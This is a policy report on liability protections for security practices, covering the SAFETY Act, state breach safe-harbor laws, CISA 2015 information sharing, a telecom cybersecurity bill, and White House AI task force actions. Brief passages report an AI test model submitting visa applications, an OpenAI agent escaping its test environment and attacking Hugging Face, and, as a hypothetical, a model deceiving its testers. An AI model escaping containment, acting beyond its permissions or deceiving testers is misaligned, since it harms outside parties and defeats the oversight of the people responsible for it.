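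Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the SAFETY Act argument lowered that figure. Even a weak argument can be worth making when so much money is at stake. A 10 percent chance of defeating $800 million in claims would be worth $80 million to a company and its insurers, not counting legal fees and bad publicity.

In December 2015, Inside Government Contracts noted that nobody had yet tested the Act's protections in court. The Las Vegas suits raised the question but did not settle it, and no court appears to have ruled since on the cap, the bar on suing customers or the presumption that comes with certification. A company that applies today still relies largely on the department's reading of the statute.

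### Attempts to measure the benefits

The government has mostly evaluated how well the program handles applications. The department hired the Homeland Security Institute, a research organization, to study its procedures, and later paid the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to check whether it had followed the institute's advice. The insurance broker Marsh reviewed how the department decides how much insurance a seller must carry. None of the three set out to measure whether approved sites became harder to attack.

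The White House budget office came closer to judging the results in 2008, when it rated the program "Effective," with scores of 80 percent for results and 100 percent for purpose and design. But it used the number of applications as one of its long-term outcomes, on the theory that more applications would lead to more effective technology on the market. To show that liability was a real concern, it cited the litigation over the two attacks on the World Trade Center. Those cases gave sellers a reason to worry, but they do not show that any seller would have withheld a product without the Act. The office also stated that the program avoids "unintended subsidies," which would include relief for companies that would have sold their products anyway, but it did not estimate how many approvals went to such companies.

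Congress has also focused on how the Act is administered. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2006) held a hearing, *Helping Business Protect the Homeland*, on whether the department was implementing the Act effectively. Nextgov's *Lawmakers debate anti-terrorism technology progress* (2006) reported that lawmakers and officials saw progress but wanted a system that did more for advanced technology and for small and minority-owned businesses. Witnesses at another House hearing five years later were again due to explain the application process, according to Thompson (2011) in *Unlocking the SAFETY Act's Potential to Promote Technology and Combat Terrorism*.

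A better study would compare approved stadiums with similar ones that never applied, before and after approval. Terrorist attacks are too rare to serve as the measure, so researchers would need something like the share of test weapons that inspectors got inside. They would also want to follow rejected applicants to see whether they sold their products anyway, though the department's confidentiality rules make that difficult. No published study appears to have done either.

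Supporters can point to changes at particular sites. Jones and colleagues credit the program with helping to raise security standards at arenas across the country. Fenton and Schultz give the most detailed account in *SAFETY Act Protects Anti-Terrorism Technology Providers Against Liability*. Richard Fenton headed security at Ilitch Holdings, whose affiliated businesses include Detroit's professional baseball and hockey teams. His staff collected best-practice documents from four sports leagues and other bodies, identified the measures they had in common, and assessed the company's venues against them. The company then revised its operating procedures and made what Fenton calls "a significant capital investment" in security technology. The department later certified the security program at the company's new hockey arena.

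This is evidence that an owner can improve its security while seeking approval, which a count of approvals cannot show. It is weaker evidence that legal relief caused the improvement, because Fenton also credits advice and training from the leagues' security offices and other parts of the Department of Homeland Security. The company might have made many of the same changes with that help alone. Fenton's co-author, Andrea Schultz, worked in the SAFETY Act office.

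The supporters' other main evidence is that companies renew their approvals, which they presumably would not do if the approvals were worthless. But a renewal shows only that a company values approval at more than the cost of renewing, not that it would spend millions of dollars on new security to get the same relief. The department estimates that a renewal form takes 80 hours at $100 an hour, or $8,000, and renewing is cheap even if lawyers and fresh evidence cost several times as much.

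Companies may value approval for reasons other than legal relief. Contemporary Services Corporation advertised its approval prominently on its website, according to the Los Angeles Times. Jones and colleagues list a stronger reputation and lower insurance premiums among the benefits, and say some customers require approval before they buy. A guard company might therefore renew its approval to win contracts even if it doubted the liability cap would hold up in court.

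Skeptics can cite the Las Vegas case as a reason for such doubt. MGM, the company with the most to gain from the Act, had no determination from the Secretary that the attack was terrorism, met public outrage and settled for $800 million. Defenders can reply that MGM was trying to apply the Act well beyond its usual use, so its failure to win a ruling is weak evidence of how a court would treat an approved seller after an attack that the Secretary had determined to be terrorism. The Act's costs are just as uncertain, because the liability cap does not appear to have reduced any victim's compensation so far.

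## Laws that reward companies for meeting a cybersecurity standard

SAFETY Act protection requires a federal review and applies only to terrorist attacks. State cybersecurity laws cover more ordinary events, mostly leaks of personal data, and generally no official checks the company beforehand. *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, covers nine states that limit what a company can owe after a breach. Five of them require the company to follow a recognized cybersecurity framework, while Tennessee and Nebraska require no standard.

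| State and year in force | Relief | What the company must do | Does gross negligence forfeit the relief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Affirmative defense to tort claims over a data breach | Follow a written program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework | No separate exclusion |
| Utah, 2021 | Affirmative defense to any claim under Utah law over inadequate security | Much the same as in Ohio | No separate exclusion |
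| Iowa, 2023 | Affirmative defense to tort claims over a data breach | Much the same as in Ohio | No separate exclusion |
| Oklahoma, 2026 | No civil penalties, and an affirmative defense to suits under the state's breach notification act | Use "reasonable safeguards" and notify people of breaches | No separate exclusion |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages in tort claims over a data breach | Follow a written program that conforms to a recognized framework | Yes |
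| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages, for companies with fewer than 250 employees | Maintain a program that conforms to a recognized framework, scaled to the company's size | No separate exclusion |
| Tennessee, 2024 | No class actions | Nothing | Yes |
| Nebraska, 2025 | No class actions | Nothing | Yes |
| Nevada, 2010 | No damages for a data breach | Meet the payment card industry's security standard or, if it takes no cards, encrypt data that leaves its control | Yes |

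Nevada gives the strongest protection to companies that comply, but its program is not voluntary, because the state requires companies to meet the payment card standard or encrypt their data. Ohio's legislature, by contrast, wrote into its act that it was offering an incentive and not creating a minimum standard, so that victims could not use the act against companies that declined to take part.

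### How a company would prove the Ohio defense

Suppose a hacker breaks into an Ohio retailer through a server with a known flaw and copies customers' bank details, and the customers sue for negligence. To use the defense under *Section 1354.02* of the Ohio Revised Code, the retailer must show that it created, maintained and complied with a written program. The program must contain administrative safeguards such as staff training, technical safeguards such as encryption, and physical safeguards such as a locked server room.

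The required scale of the program depends on the company's size, resources and data, and on the cost and availability of security tools, as the law firm Locke Lord (2018) notes. A corner shop can therefore qualify with a program that would be inadequate for a bank.

Next, the retailer has to match its program to a framework. *Section 1354.03* (2023) of the code lets it choose from several, including the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two of NIST's more detailed catalogs of security measures, and the international ISO 27000 standards. It can also combine them. The same section is stricter for regulated companies. For example, a hospital that relies on the federal security rules for health data must reasonably conform to all of those rules.

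Every framework on Ohio's list earns the same defense, so a company has a reason to pick the least demanding one, and the law sets no higher standard than that. The law firm ZwillGen asked why a business would adopt the longer of the two NIST catalogs when the shorter one, in effect a slimmed-down version, would also qualify. It also noted that some of the laws on the list do not always address specific cybersecurity requirements.

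The retailer will find it hardest to show that it was following its own program when the breach occurred, which Hunton Andrews Kurth lists among the law's conditions. If its policy was to fix known flaws within 30 days and this server had gone 90 days without a fix, the customers' lawyers will argue that it broke its own rule. The retailer can reply that it fixed nearly all of its other servers on time and that the law requires only reasonable conformance. The NIST framework will not settle the argument, because it recommends maintaining software in keeping with the risk but sets no deadline in days.

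Each side would probably hire an expert, and the jury would hear mostly the same evidence as in an ordinary negligence case. A retailer that raises the defense also gives the customers' lawyers a reason to demand its internal records. Companies cannot always keep such records private anyway. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on how hackers had stolen its customers' data.

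The defense changes the result only if a jury would find that the company followed a recognized framework but was still careless. This could happen if attackers used a new method that the framework did not yet cover but that a careful company would have guarded against.

No court appears to have decided whether a company met the conditions of the Ohio defense, although the law has been in force for eight years. One likely reason is that companies tend to settle large data breach cases before a court would consider the defense. A judge ruling on an early motion to dismiss usually looks only at the victims' complaint, which will not contain the evidence the company needs. The court would consider that evidence months or years later, after the two sides have exchanged documents. The defense may still lower the settlement, since the victims' lawyers have to allow for the chance of losing. Crowell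 & Moring mention early settlement talks among the uses of these laws.

The defense also applies only to tort claims brought under Ohio law or in Ohio's courts. If a company's customers are spread evenly across the United States, about 3.5 percent of them live in Ohio. The rest can often sue in their home states under those states' laws, where the Ohio defense would not help. Crowell & Moring warn that a program good enough for one state may fall short in another. A company that operates nationally therefore gets liability relief in only a few of the states where it pays for security.

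### Variations in Utah, Iowa and Oklahoma

Utah's defense covers more than Ohio's because it is not limited to torts. It can also defeat a claim that a company responded badly to a breach or failed to notify people properly, if the company's program included procedures for both and the company followed them.

In Utah, a company loses the defense if it actually knew of a threat, did not apply a known remedy within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. Under the law, a risk assessment meant to improve security does not count as knowledge of a threat. Without that exception, the condition would discourage companies from looking for weaknesses.

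Iowa has an unusual test of a program's scale. A program is large enough if it costs at least as much to run as the company's estimate of its maximum probable loss from a data breach, which is based on the possible damage multiplied by its probability. A company that sees a 2 percent chance of a $50 million loss would have to spend $1 million. Unlike a general framework, this test ties the standard to the size of the danger. But the company makes the estimate itself, so an optimistic estimate lowers the amount it has to spend.

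Oklahoma's "reasonable safeguards" are close to what negligence law already expects of a company. A careful company mainly gains freedom from the civil penalties in the state's breach notification act.

### Punitive damages and class actions

In Connecticut, a company that follows a recognized framework does not have to pay punitive damages unless the breach resulted from gross negligence or from willful or wanton conduct. Connecticut courts generally award punitive damages only for reckless, intentional or wanton conduct, so the exception covers nearly every case in which a company would need the protection. In ordinary tort cases, the courts also limit punitive damages to the victim's litigation costs, which further reduces the protection's value.

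Texas offers a better deal to the companies it covers. A victim there must normally prove fraud, malice or gross negligence to win punitive damages, which Texas calls exemplary damages. The safe harbor has no exclusion for gross negligence, so it protects a company from these damages in some of the cases where they are a real threat. The company must show that it had a qualifying program at the time of the breach.

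Texas also adjusts its standard to the size of the business. A company with fewer than 20 employees needs only simple measures such as password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 employees must adopt a basic set of controls from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, and one with 100 to 249 must follow a full cybersecurity framework. Larger companies, including the leading AI developers, get no protection.

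Tennessee and Nebraska reverse the burden of proof. Victims who want to sue as a class would probably have to prove that gross negligence or something worse caused the breach, and the company does not have to show that it met a standard. If a breach costs each of a million customers $50, a successful class action would cost the company $50 million. If instead only one customer in a thousand sues, each alone, the company would owe $50,000.

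These bans may not work in federal court, where many large data breach cases end up. In *Shady Grove v. Allstate* (2010), the US Supreme Court allowed a class action in federal court that New York law prohibited, because the federal rules on class actions took priority. A company could argue that the Tennessee and Nebraska laws limit its liability, which states may do, and don't just change court procedure.

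Gross negligence is roughly an extreme departure from ordinary care, so a company in either state can be careless and still keep this relief. A legislature that later wanted to attract companies to a demanding standard would have to offer them more.

### A veto in Florida

In 2024, Florida's legislature passed a bill that would have protected companies and local governments from liability for cybersecurity incidents if they substantially complied with listed standards. Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it that June. He wrote that the bill's broad protection would encourage companies to do the minimum, which could leave Floridians' data less secure.

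The objection is strongest for companies that already do more than the standard requires. Once they have the full protection, further spending no longer reduces their expected liability, and they may cut back. Companies with poor security, however, would have to improve to qualify. The effect on the public depends on how many companies start above the standard and how many start below it, which neither the legislature nor the governor had measured.

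DeSantis's criticism applies less strongly to Ohio's law. The law gives companies narrower relief, so the public loses less if the standard turns out to be too easy to meet.

### Whether the state laws changed behavior

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these laws led more companies to adopt a framework. The number of states with such laws grew from one in 2010 to nine in 2026, but this shows only that more legislatures support the idea.

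The effect of Ohio's law would be hard to measure because companies do not register for the defense or obtain a certificate, so nobody has a list of those that tried to qualify. A survey could compare companies in Ohio with similar ones in Indiana or Pennsylvania before and after 2018, but it would have to separate the law's influence from that of insurers and large customers, who often demand the same frameworks. Companies that operate in several states would complicate the comparison further because they usually run one security program across all their locations.

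These laws probably have only a small effect on whether companies adopt a standard, since the relief is uncertain and covers only a fraction of the claims against a national company. The protection might persuade a business that was already considering a framework for other reasons, but it is less likely to justify an expensive program that the business would otherwise have rejected.

### Lower penalties for health companies

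Congress has made a more modest offer to the health industry. Federal rules under HIPAA, the main American law on health privacy, require hospitals, insurers and many of their contractors to secure electronic patient records, and the Department of Health and Human Services can fine those that do not. In January 2021, Congress amended the HITECH Act, the 2009 law that had increased these fines.

Under the amendment, the department must consider whether a company has adequately shown that it had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous twelve months. If so, the department may reduce the fine, end an audit early and favorably, or agree to milder terms in a settlement. The company can choose its practices from NIST's guidance, a set that government and industry developed for health care, or other cybersecurity programs with a basis in federal law.

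The twelve-month rule prevents a company from getting leniency by adopting a framework just after a breach. Ohio has no waiting period, so a company there could in principle qualify with a program it finished the day before the breach. The health department has also told companies that they need evidence of using the practices throughout the organization for the full twelve months, and that a written policy is not enough.

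The arrangement is voluntary, since the department cannot increase a company's fine for lacking recognized practices. But a hospital must obey the HIPAA security rule whether or not it adopts those practices, and can be fined for breaking it in either case. Patients therefore keep a minimum level of protection even if the incentive fails, which Ohio's law does not guarantee to customers of an otherwise unregulated business.

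The offer's main weakness is that companies cannot tell what it is worth. The department does not have to reduce the penalty, and the amendment contains no formula for doing so. The amendment also does not stop private lawsuits, which can cost far more than the fine. After hackers stole the records of almost 79 million people from the health insurer Anthem, the company paid the department $16 million in 2018 and settled a class action for $115 million. If the amendment had been in force and Anthem had earned a 50 percent reduction in the penalty, it would have saved $8 million out of $131 million.

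### The telecommunications bill

The most recent federal proposal concerns telephone and internet companies. Over several years, the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies, including Verizon and AT&T. According to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*, the hackers obtained records of whom people called, when and from where, and sometimes intercepted calls and texts. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent targets, including Donald Trump and JD Vance.

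The government first responded with binding rules. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, with immediate effect, as Lawfare explained. The commission also planned to require each carrier to certify annually that it had a plan for managing cybersecurity risks. In November 2025, after Republicans had taken control of the commission, it repealed the ruling and dropped its plans.

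There was strong evidence that carriers needed better security. Biden administration officials had concluded that basic measures, such as prompt software updates and multi-factor authentication for administrators' accounts, would have made the Salt Typhoon campaign much harder and costlier. Senator Mark Warner criticized the repeal. He and other Democrats warned that voluntary codes without penalties would let the Chinese government continue its hacking, The Record reported.

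Ten months later, Warner joined Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, in proposing a voluntary code. Under the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act*, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency would host a working group of government and industry members to write best practices for carriers and their suppliers. The government members would come from the communications regulator, the National Security Agency and five other bodies. The industry members would represent large and small carriers, equipment makers, and software and cloud providers, alongside independent experts and operators of state and local emergency networks.

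The working group would first meet within 120 days of the bill becoming law. It would have 18 months from passage to produce the best practices, and would review them every two years or after a major incident (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, carriers might not have a standard to follow until the middle of 2028.

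A company could then ask a third-party assessor to certify that it had adopted the best practices and was maintaining them. The working group would set the criteria for assessors and create a network of eligible ones. Certification would fix one of the problems with Ohio's law, since a carrier could hold a certificate before anyone sued it. It would also make the assessors' quality crucial, because the companies they inspect would presumably choose and pay them.

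Industry would have considerable influence over the standard. The working group would write the detailed policy itself, generally deciding by majority vote, and the agency's head would co-chair it with someone the industry members elect. The bill tries to limit self-dealing by requiring members to disclose their financial interests and to stay out of any decision from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit." Read strictly, that rule could bar every carrier from voting on the standard, since an easy standard would save them all money, but a looser reading would bar hardly anyone.

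### The dispute over the bill's liability limits

Cruz argues that a voluntary standard can keep up with new threats better than "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated." He made a similar case for partnership with industry in an earlier statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*. Warner called the bill "a good start." According to the sponsors' summary, which Starks quotes, telecommunications lacks a common set of best practices made specifically for the industry.

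Speed is not a strong reason to prefer a voluntary standard, because a regulator can also revise its rules every two years, and the repealed ruling did not prescribe detailed technical measures that would soon have been obsolete. Support from both parties is a better argument for the bill. The binding rules lasted only ten months, and a less strict standard may do more good if it survives changes of government.

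The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects to what companies would get in return. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, published in November 2026, its executive director, Alan Butler, writes that the bill would limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them. He considers this especially dangerous now because AI systems let people discover vulnerabilities in old software much faster than before.

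Butler's point about timing shows a weakness in any certificate that outlasts the threats it was based on. A carrier could pass its assessment in January and be vulnerable to a new kind of attack by March. If it keeps its legal protection in the meantime, it has less reason to update its defenses quickly. The bill provides for updates after major incidents, as its sponsors can point out, but those updates would come too late for the victims of the incidents that prompted them.

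The limit on state enforcement matters more now that the Federal Communications Commission has repealed its ruling, because state attorneys general are among the few officials who can still penalize a carrier for poor security. Restricting them would remove a threat that works even when individual victims cannot prove a loss, as may be true of many people whose call records Salt Typhoon took. Carriers would reasonably reply that complying with different demands from dozens of states is expensive, and that a single national standard would let them spend the money on security instead.

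Whether the public would gain from the exchange also depends on which period it is compared with. There are no federal rules now, so a certificate that some carriers earn in return for legal relief might improve security. But compared with the rules in force in early 2025, the public would be giving up legal rights to get volunteers to do some of what the government had required of every carrier without offering legal relief.

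Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in November 2026, but Democrats boycotted the meeting, according to *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (Johnson, 2026). The boycott followed the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of the Senate from January, and a dispute over a nomination. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, though Warner could reintroduce it under the new majority. The liability protections in a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information expire sooner, on December 11, unless Congress renews them, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

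## Legal protection for sharing threat information and reporting incidents

A company that finds an intruder on its network can help others by describing the attack, since the intruder may use the same methods elsewhere. But its lawyers may advise against this because customers could sue it for handing over their data, a competitor could accuse it of breaking antitrust law by cooperating with rivals, and a regulator could use its report against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of that risk. Unlike Ohio's data breach law, it encourages companies to share information rather than improve their security. Its protection is also narrower because it covers only the sharing, so victims can still sue the company over the breach if its carelessness let the intruder in.

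Suppose a bank sees a 10 percent chance of paying $100 million over a breach, and a 1 percent chance of paying $2 million over what it tells others about the breach. Its expected liability is $10 million for the breach and $20,000 for the sharing. The Act removes only the $20,000. That saving might persuade the bank to share a description of the attack, which costs little, but it would not pay for a new security system.

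### How the 2015 Act works

The Act, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Cybersecurity* (2024), lets the bank monitor its own systems for cybersecurity purposes, regardless of other laws. The bank can also monitor another organization's systems with written consent.

The bank can then share two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of the attacker's server or the software flaw that let the attacker in. A "defensive measure" is something that counters the threat, such as a filter that blocks the attacker's software. The bank can share both with other companies and with federal, state and local governments, but not with foreign powers. It can attach lawful restrictions, such as a ban on sharing the information further, and recipients must obey them.

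Before sharing an indicator, the bank must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat, either by reviewing the material itself or by using software. The duty covers only information that the bank knows at the time to be about a specific person, so the bank should not lose its protection because of an honest oversight.

The Department of Homeland Security runs a channel that receives indicators in real time and automatically passes them to five other departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The version Congress enacted protects a company from lawsuits over sharing with the government only if the company follows the rules for this channel. Electronic reports generally have to go through it, with exceptions that include follow-up messages about an earlier report and a regulated company's messages to its own federal regulator.

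If the bank has followed these steps, courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over its monitoring or sharing, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Protection from liability* (2024). This immunity is the strongest form of relief. Another version of the bill before Congress would have made an exception for gross negligence or willful misconduct, but the enacted law does not. The immunity does not cover defensive measures that a company operates, so if the bank's filter knocks a customer's business offline, the customer can still sue.

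The Act also has several protections against consequences other than lawsuits over sharing:

- Companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging indicators or helping one another against a cyber threat.
- A company that shares information with the government keeps its trade secrets and any legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice.
- The government must withhold the information from people who request public records.
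- Federal agencies can use it only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity, preventing a specific threat of death, and prosecuting identity theft or espionage.
- Regulators cannot use it to regulate a company's "lawful activities," though it can inform new cybersecurity rules.

Sharing under the Act is voluntary, with no duty to share information or to act on a warning from someone else (FindLaw, *Protection from liability*). The Act also does not let federal agencies require companies to share indicators or make a grant or contract depend on sharing (U.S. Government Publishing Office). The government therefore cannot use the Act to add a stronger incentive if legal protection proves too weak.

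### What stays exposed

The bank's customers can still sue it for carelessness that led to the breach, and can demand its internal records as evidence. The bank must still notify customers if state law requires it. A regulator can still investigate the breach using information from other sources. The regulator might also argue that it can use the shared information if the bank broke a security rule, since the limit on regulators protects only "lawful activities" and activities done under mandatory standards. The bank could reply that punishing it is not among the purposes for which agencies can use the information.

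An AI developer would be in a similar position if hackers tried to copy its model weights. It could describe their methods to other developers without fear of being sued over the description, but if they succeeded, the Act would not stop someone harmed with the stolen model from suing. The Act probably does not cover every AI incident. If a model deceived its testers but never threatened the security of a computer system, a report of the deception would probably not count as a cyber threat indicator.

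### How much companies have shared

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2020 that more organizations had joined the automated channel and were sharing more indicators, but that most indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. The inspector general's 2024 report found that the number of indicators shared through the channel fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns.

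The legal protection did not change in those two years, so the fall must have had other causes. This suggests that immunity alone does not keep companies sharing. But the count covers only one channel. Companies also warn one another through industry groups, private contracts and phone calls, and there is no total for all of these.

Supporters think the Act has done more than the channel's figures suggest. In *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, the law firm Wiley Rein writes that organizations have shared more information over the past decade, often relying on the Act. The firm also credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon's attacks on telecommunications companies, and quotes an FBI official who said that the bureau could not have contained the hackers as well if the companies had not invited its technical teams in. The remark is good evidence that cooperation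 helped, but weaker evidence that the Act did, because companies under attack by a foreign government have other reasons to call the FBI.

### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. A House committee unanimously approved a long-term renewal that month, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). Paul accuses the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs the sharing channel, of suppressing conservative speech. A year later, he still insisted that any long-term renewal include a speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

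Congress has since extended the Act three times through spending laws.

| Date of the law | New end date | Lapse just before it |
|---|---|---|
| November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 | About six weeks |
| February 3, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | A few days |
| September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | None |

The protections run until December 11, 2026, although news reports disagree about whether they still exist. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*, writes that Congress let them lapse in January 2026 after a brief reinstatement. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reports that the February law revived them by changing the end date. Section 2011 of the next spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), replaced "September 30, 2026" with "December 11,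 2026." The president signed that bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

The Act's protections may continue after that. On December 8, House members introduced another stopgap that would fund the government through March 19 and extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending*). The House has also passed a defense bill, 216 to 212, that would renew the Act for ten years (The Record, *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes as part of House's defense bill*). Paul will no longer chair the Senate's homeland security committee once Democrats take control in January, which may make a long renewal easier.

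A lapse does not expose a company to lawsuits over its earlier sharing, because the Act's expiry provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Effective period*, preserves protection for anything the company did before the end date. Companies that shared information during the lapses also have a good argument that they are protected. The amended Act describes a single unbroken period beginning in December 2015, and Wiley Rein considers the February renewal retroactive to September 30, 2025. But a company deciding whether to share in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would later renew the Act this way, so the renewal could not have encouraged it to share then.

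Lawyers and officials expected the first lapse to reduce sharing. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) pointed to the loss of the antitrust and public-records protections as well as the immunity. Cybersecurity Dive reported fears that the government was receiving less information from companies worried about legal risks. No published study appears to have measured a change. The first lapse would make a poor test because it began at the same time as a long government shutdown, so a drop in reports could have come from the lack of federal staff to handle them.

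The short extensions may do more damage than the lapses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that companies cannot tell whether to rely on the Act when making long-term plans. DiMolfetta's *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (2026) reports that 35 industry groups had asked Congress for a longer extension and want the protections to last through 2035. An AI developer would have even more reason to worry about short extensions if it had to spend years improving its security in exchange for legal relief.

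### What the White House wants from AI developers

In October 2026, the leaders of the White House's AI task force warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility." According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

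The task force issued no new rules to back its warning, and it did not discuss any new laws or regulations at its first official meeting, on October 15. It gave itself 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Developers that had signed the White House's voluntary accord in September had a political reason to cooperate, but the task force had not offered them any legal relief.

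AI developers had been slow to disclose incidents, which was good reason to want faster reports. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other developers then disclosed similar escapes, but many of these disclosures came weeks or months late, and some came only once outside researchers had found the escapes themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

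On November 12, the task force discussed how to let providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms, report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Michael said that work was also advancing on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and exchange information on cybersecurity.

Michael's reporting system could also fit badly with the 2015 Act, whose immunity generally requires electronic reports to go through the Department of Homeland Security's channel. The president can designate another agency to run an additional channel, but not the Department of Defense, where Michael works. If developers sent reports directly to a Defense Department system, they might not get immunity even for the cyber threat indicators in those reports. The task force could avoid this by having the Department of Homeland Security receive the reports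 first.

### The December 2026 memo

A White House memo dated December 7 came closer to offering companies a safe harbor. Stan, summarizing a Bloomberg report, describes these terms:

- For the next twelve months, executive agencies are to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats voluntarily.
- The policy covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose.
- Agencies are to review their own regulations and suggest how to reduce the legal risk a company takes on by reporting.
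- Companies remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report and for strengthening their own defenses.

The memo asks agencies for proposals but does not itself give any company a safe harbor, so companies that report an incident this month cannot yet know what protection they will get. The eventual relief could be broader than the 2015 Act's. According to Stan, it could protect a company that comes forward from legal exposure arising from the incident itself, as well as from its decision to report.

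The duty to fix reported problems limits moral hazard, because a company cannot get legal relief for reporting a weakness and then leave it in place. But the duty could discourage reports of problems that are expensive to fix. A company loses little by reporting a flaw that a $50,000 software update would fix, but a developer might prefer not to tell the government that protecting its weights from a foreign intelligence service would require rebuilding its data centers. Agencies could reduce this problem by accepting a realistic repair schedule, although a lenient one would leave the weakness open for longer.

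### What an agency can waive

An agency can give up some of its own powers over a company, but it has little control over what others do.

| Who could act against the company | What a federal agency can do about it |
|---|---|
| The agency itself | Reduce or waive a penalty if the law gives it that choice, or promise not to use the company's report against it |
| Another federal agency | Ask that agency to make the same promise |
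| A state attorney general | Generally nothing, unless Congress has given it power to preempt state law |
| Customers or strangers harmed by the incident | Generally nothing, for the same reason |

An agency can also change its own regulations, but it usually has to publish a draft and consider comments first, which could take much of the year. It cannot cancel a requirement set by statute. A later administration could withdraw a policy of leniency more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

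Agencies generally cannot bar private lawsuits because they have only the powers that Congress gives them. A victim who sues for negligence relies on state law. Federal law can preempt that claim, but an agency can preempt it only with authority from Congress. The SAFETY Act, for example, authorizes the Department of Homeland Security to cap damages.

A presidential memo does not create power that the president otherwise lacks. President George W. Bush issued a memo telling state courts to follow an international court's judgment. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that the memo could not override Texas law, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president the power to do so.

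In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies then knew how the two agencies would probably act, but private plaintiffs could still bring antitrust suits. Congress went further in its 2015 information-sharing Act, which changed the antitrust law those plaintiffs would have to rely on.

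Private claims against an AI developer could be much larger than any federal penalty, and a report that its model weights had been stolen would give victims part of the proof they need. If reporting the theft raised the developer's chance of paying $10 billion in damages from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, its expected liability would rise by $50 million, which waiving a $5 million fine would not offset.

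Congress could reduce the legal risk of reporting an incident by keeping the report out of court. A 2022 law that requires critical infrastructure companies to report major cyber incidents already does this. Victims cannot use those reports as evidence, but they can still use the company's ordinary records. A similar rule for AI developers would make reporting safer for them without taking away victims' right to sue over the theft.

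## Whether liability relief is worth enough to draw in AI developers

A developer will do little in exchange for protection from lawsuits over a stolen model if it expects to win most of them. No American court appears to have ruled on such a lawsuit. Legal experts see few precedents even on how careful companies must be when they develop AI tools, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Any estimate of a developer's exposure therefore has to rely on general negligence law.

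### What a developer might owe after a theft

Suppose a criminal group copies a developer's model weights and uses the model to attack a regional power grid. Hospital patients die, equipment burns out, and thousands of businesses close for a week. The victims sue the developer for negligence.

Victims must first persuade a judge that the developer owed them a duty to guard its weights. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that developers of high-risk models should have such a duty, but they list it among the questions scholars and lawmakers still need to resolve. The Florida ruling on stolen anthrax would help the victims, though courts in other states do not have to follow it.

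Next, the victims must show that the developer breached that duty, meaning that its security fell short of reasonable care. Matching its rivals' security would not always be enough to clear the developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner careless because the tug lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The victims could argue that better security is also cheap compared with a blackout. This argument works best against a developer that lost its weights to ordinary criminals, whom level 3 security should keep out, because stopping a foreign intelligence service costs far more.

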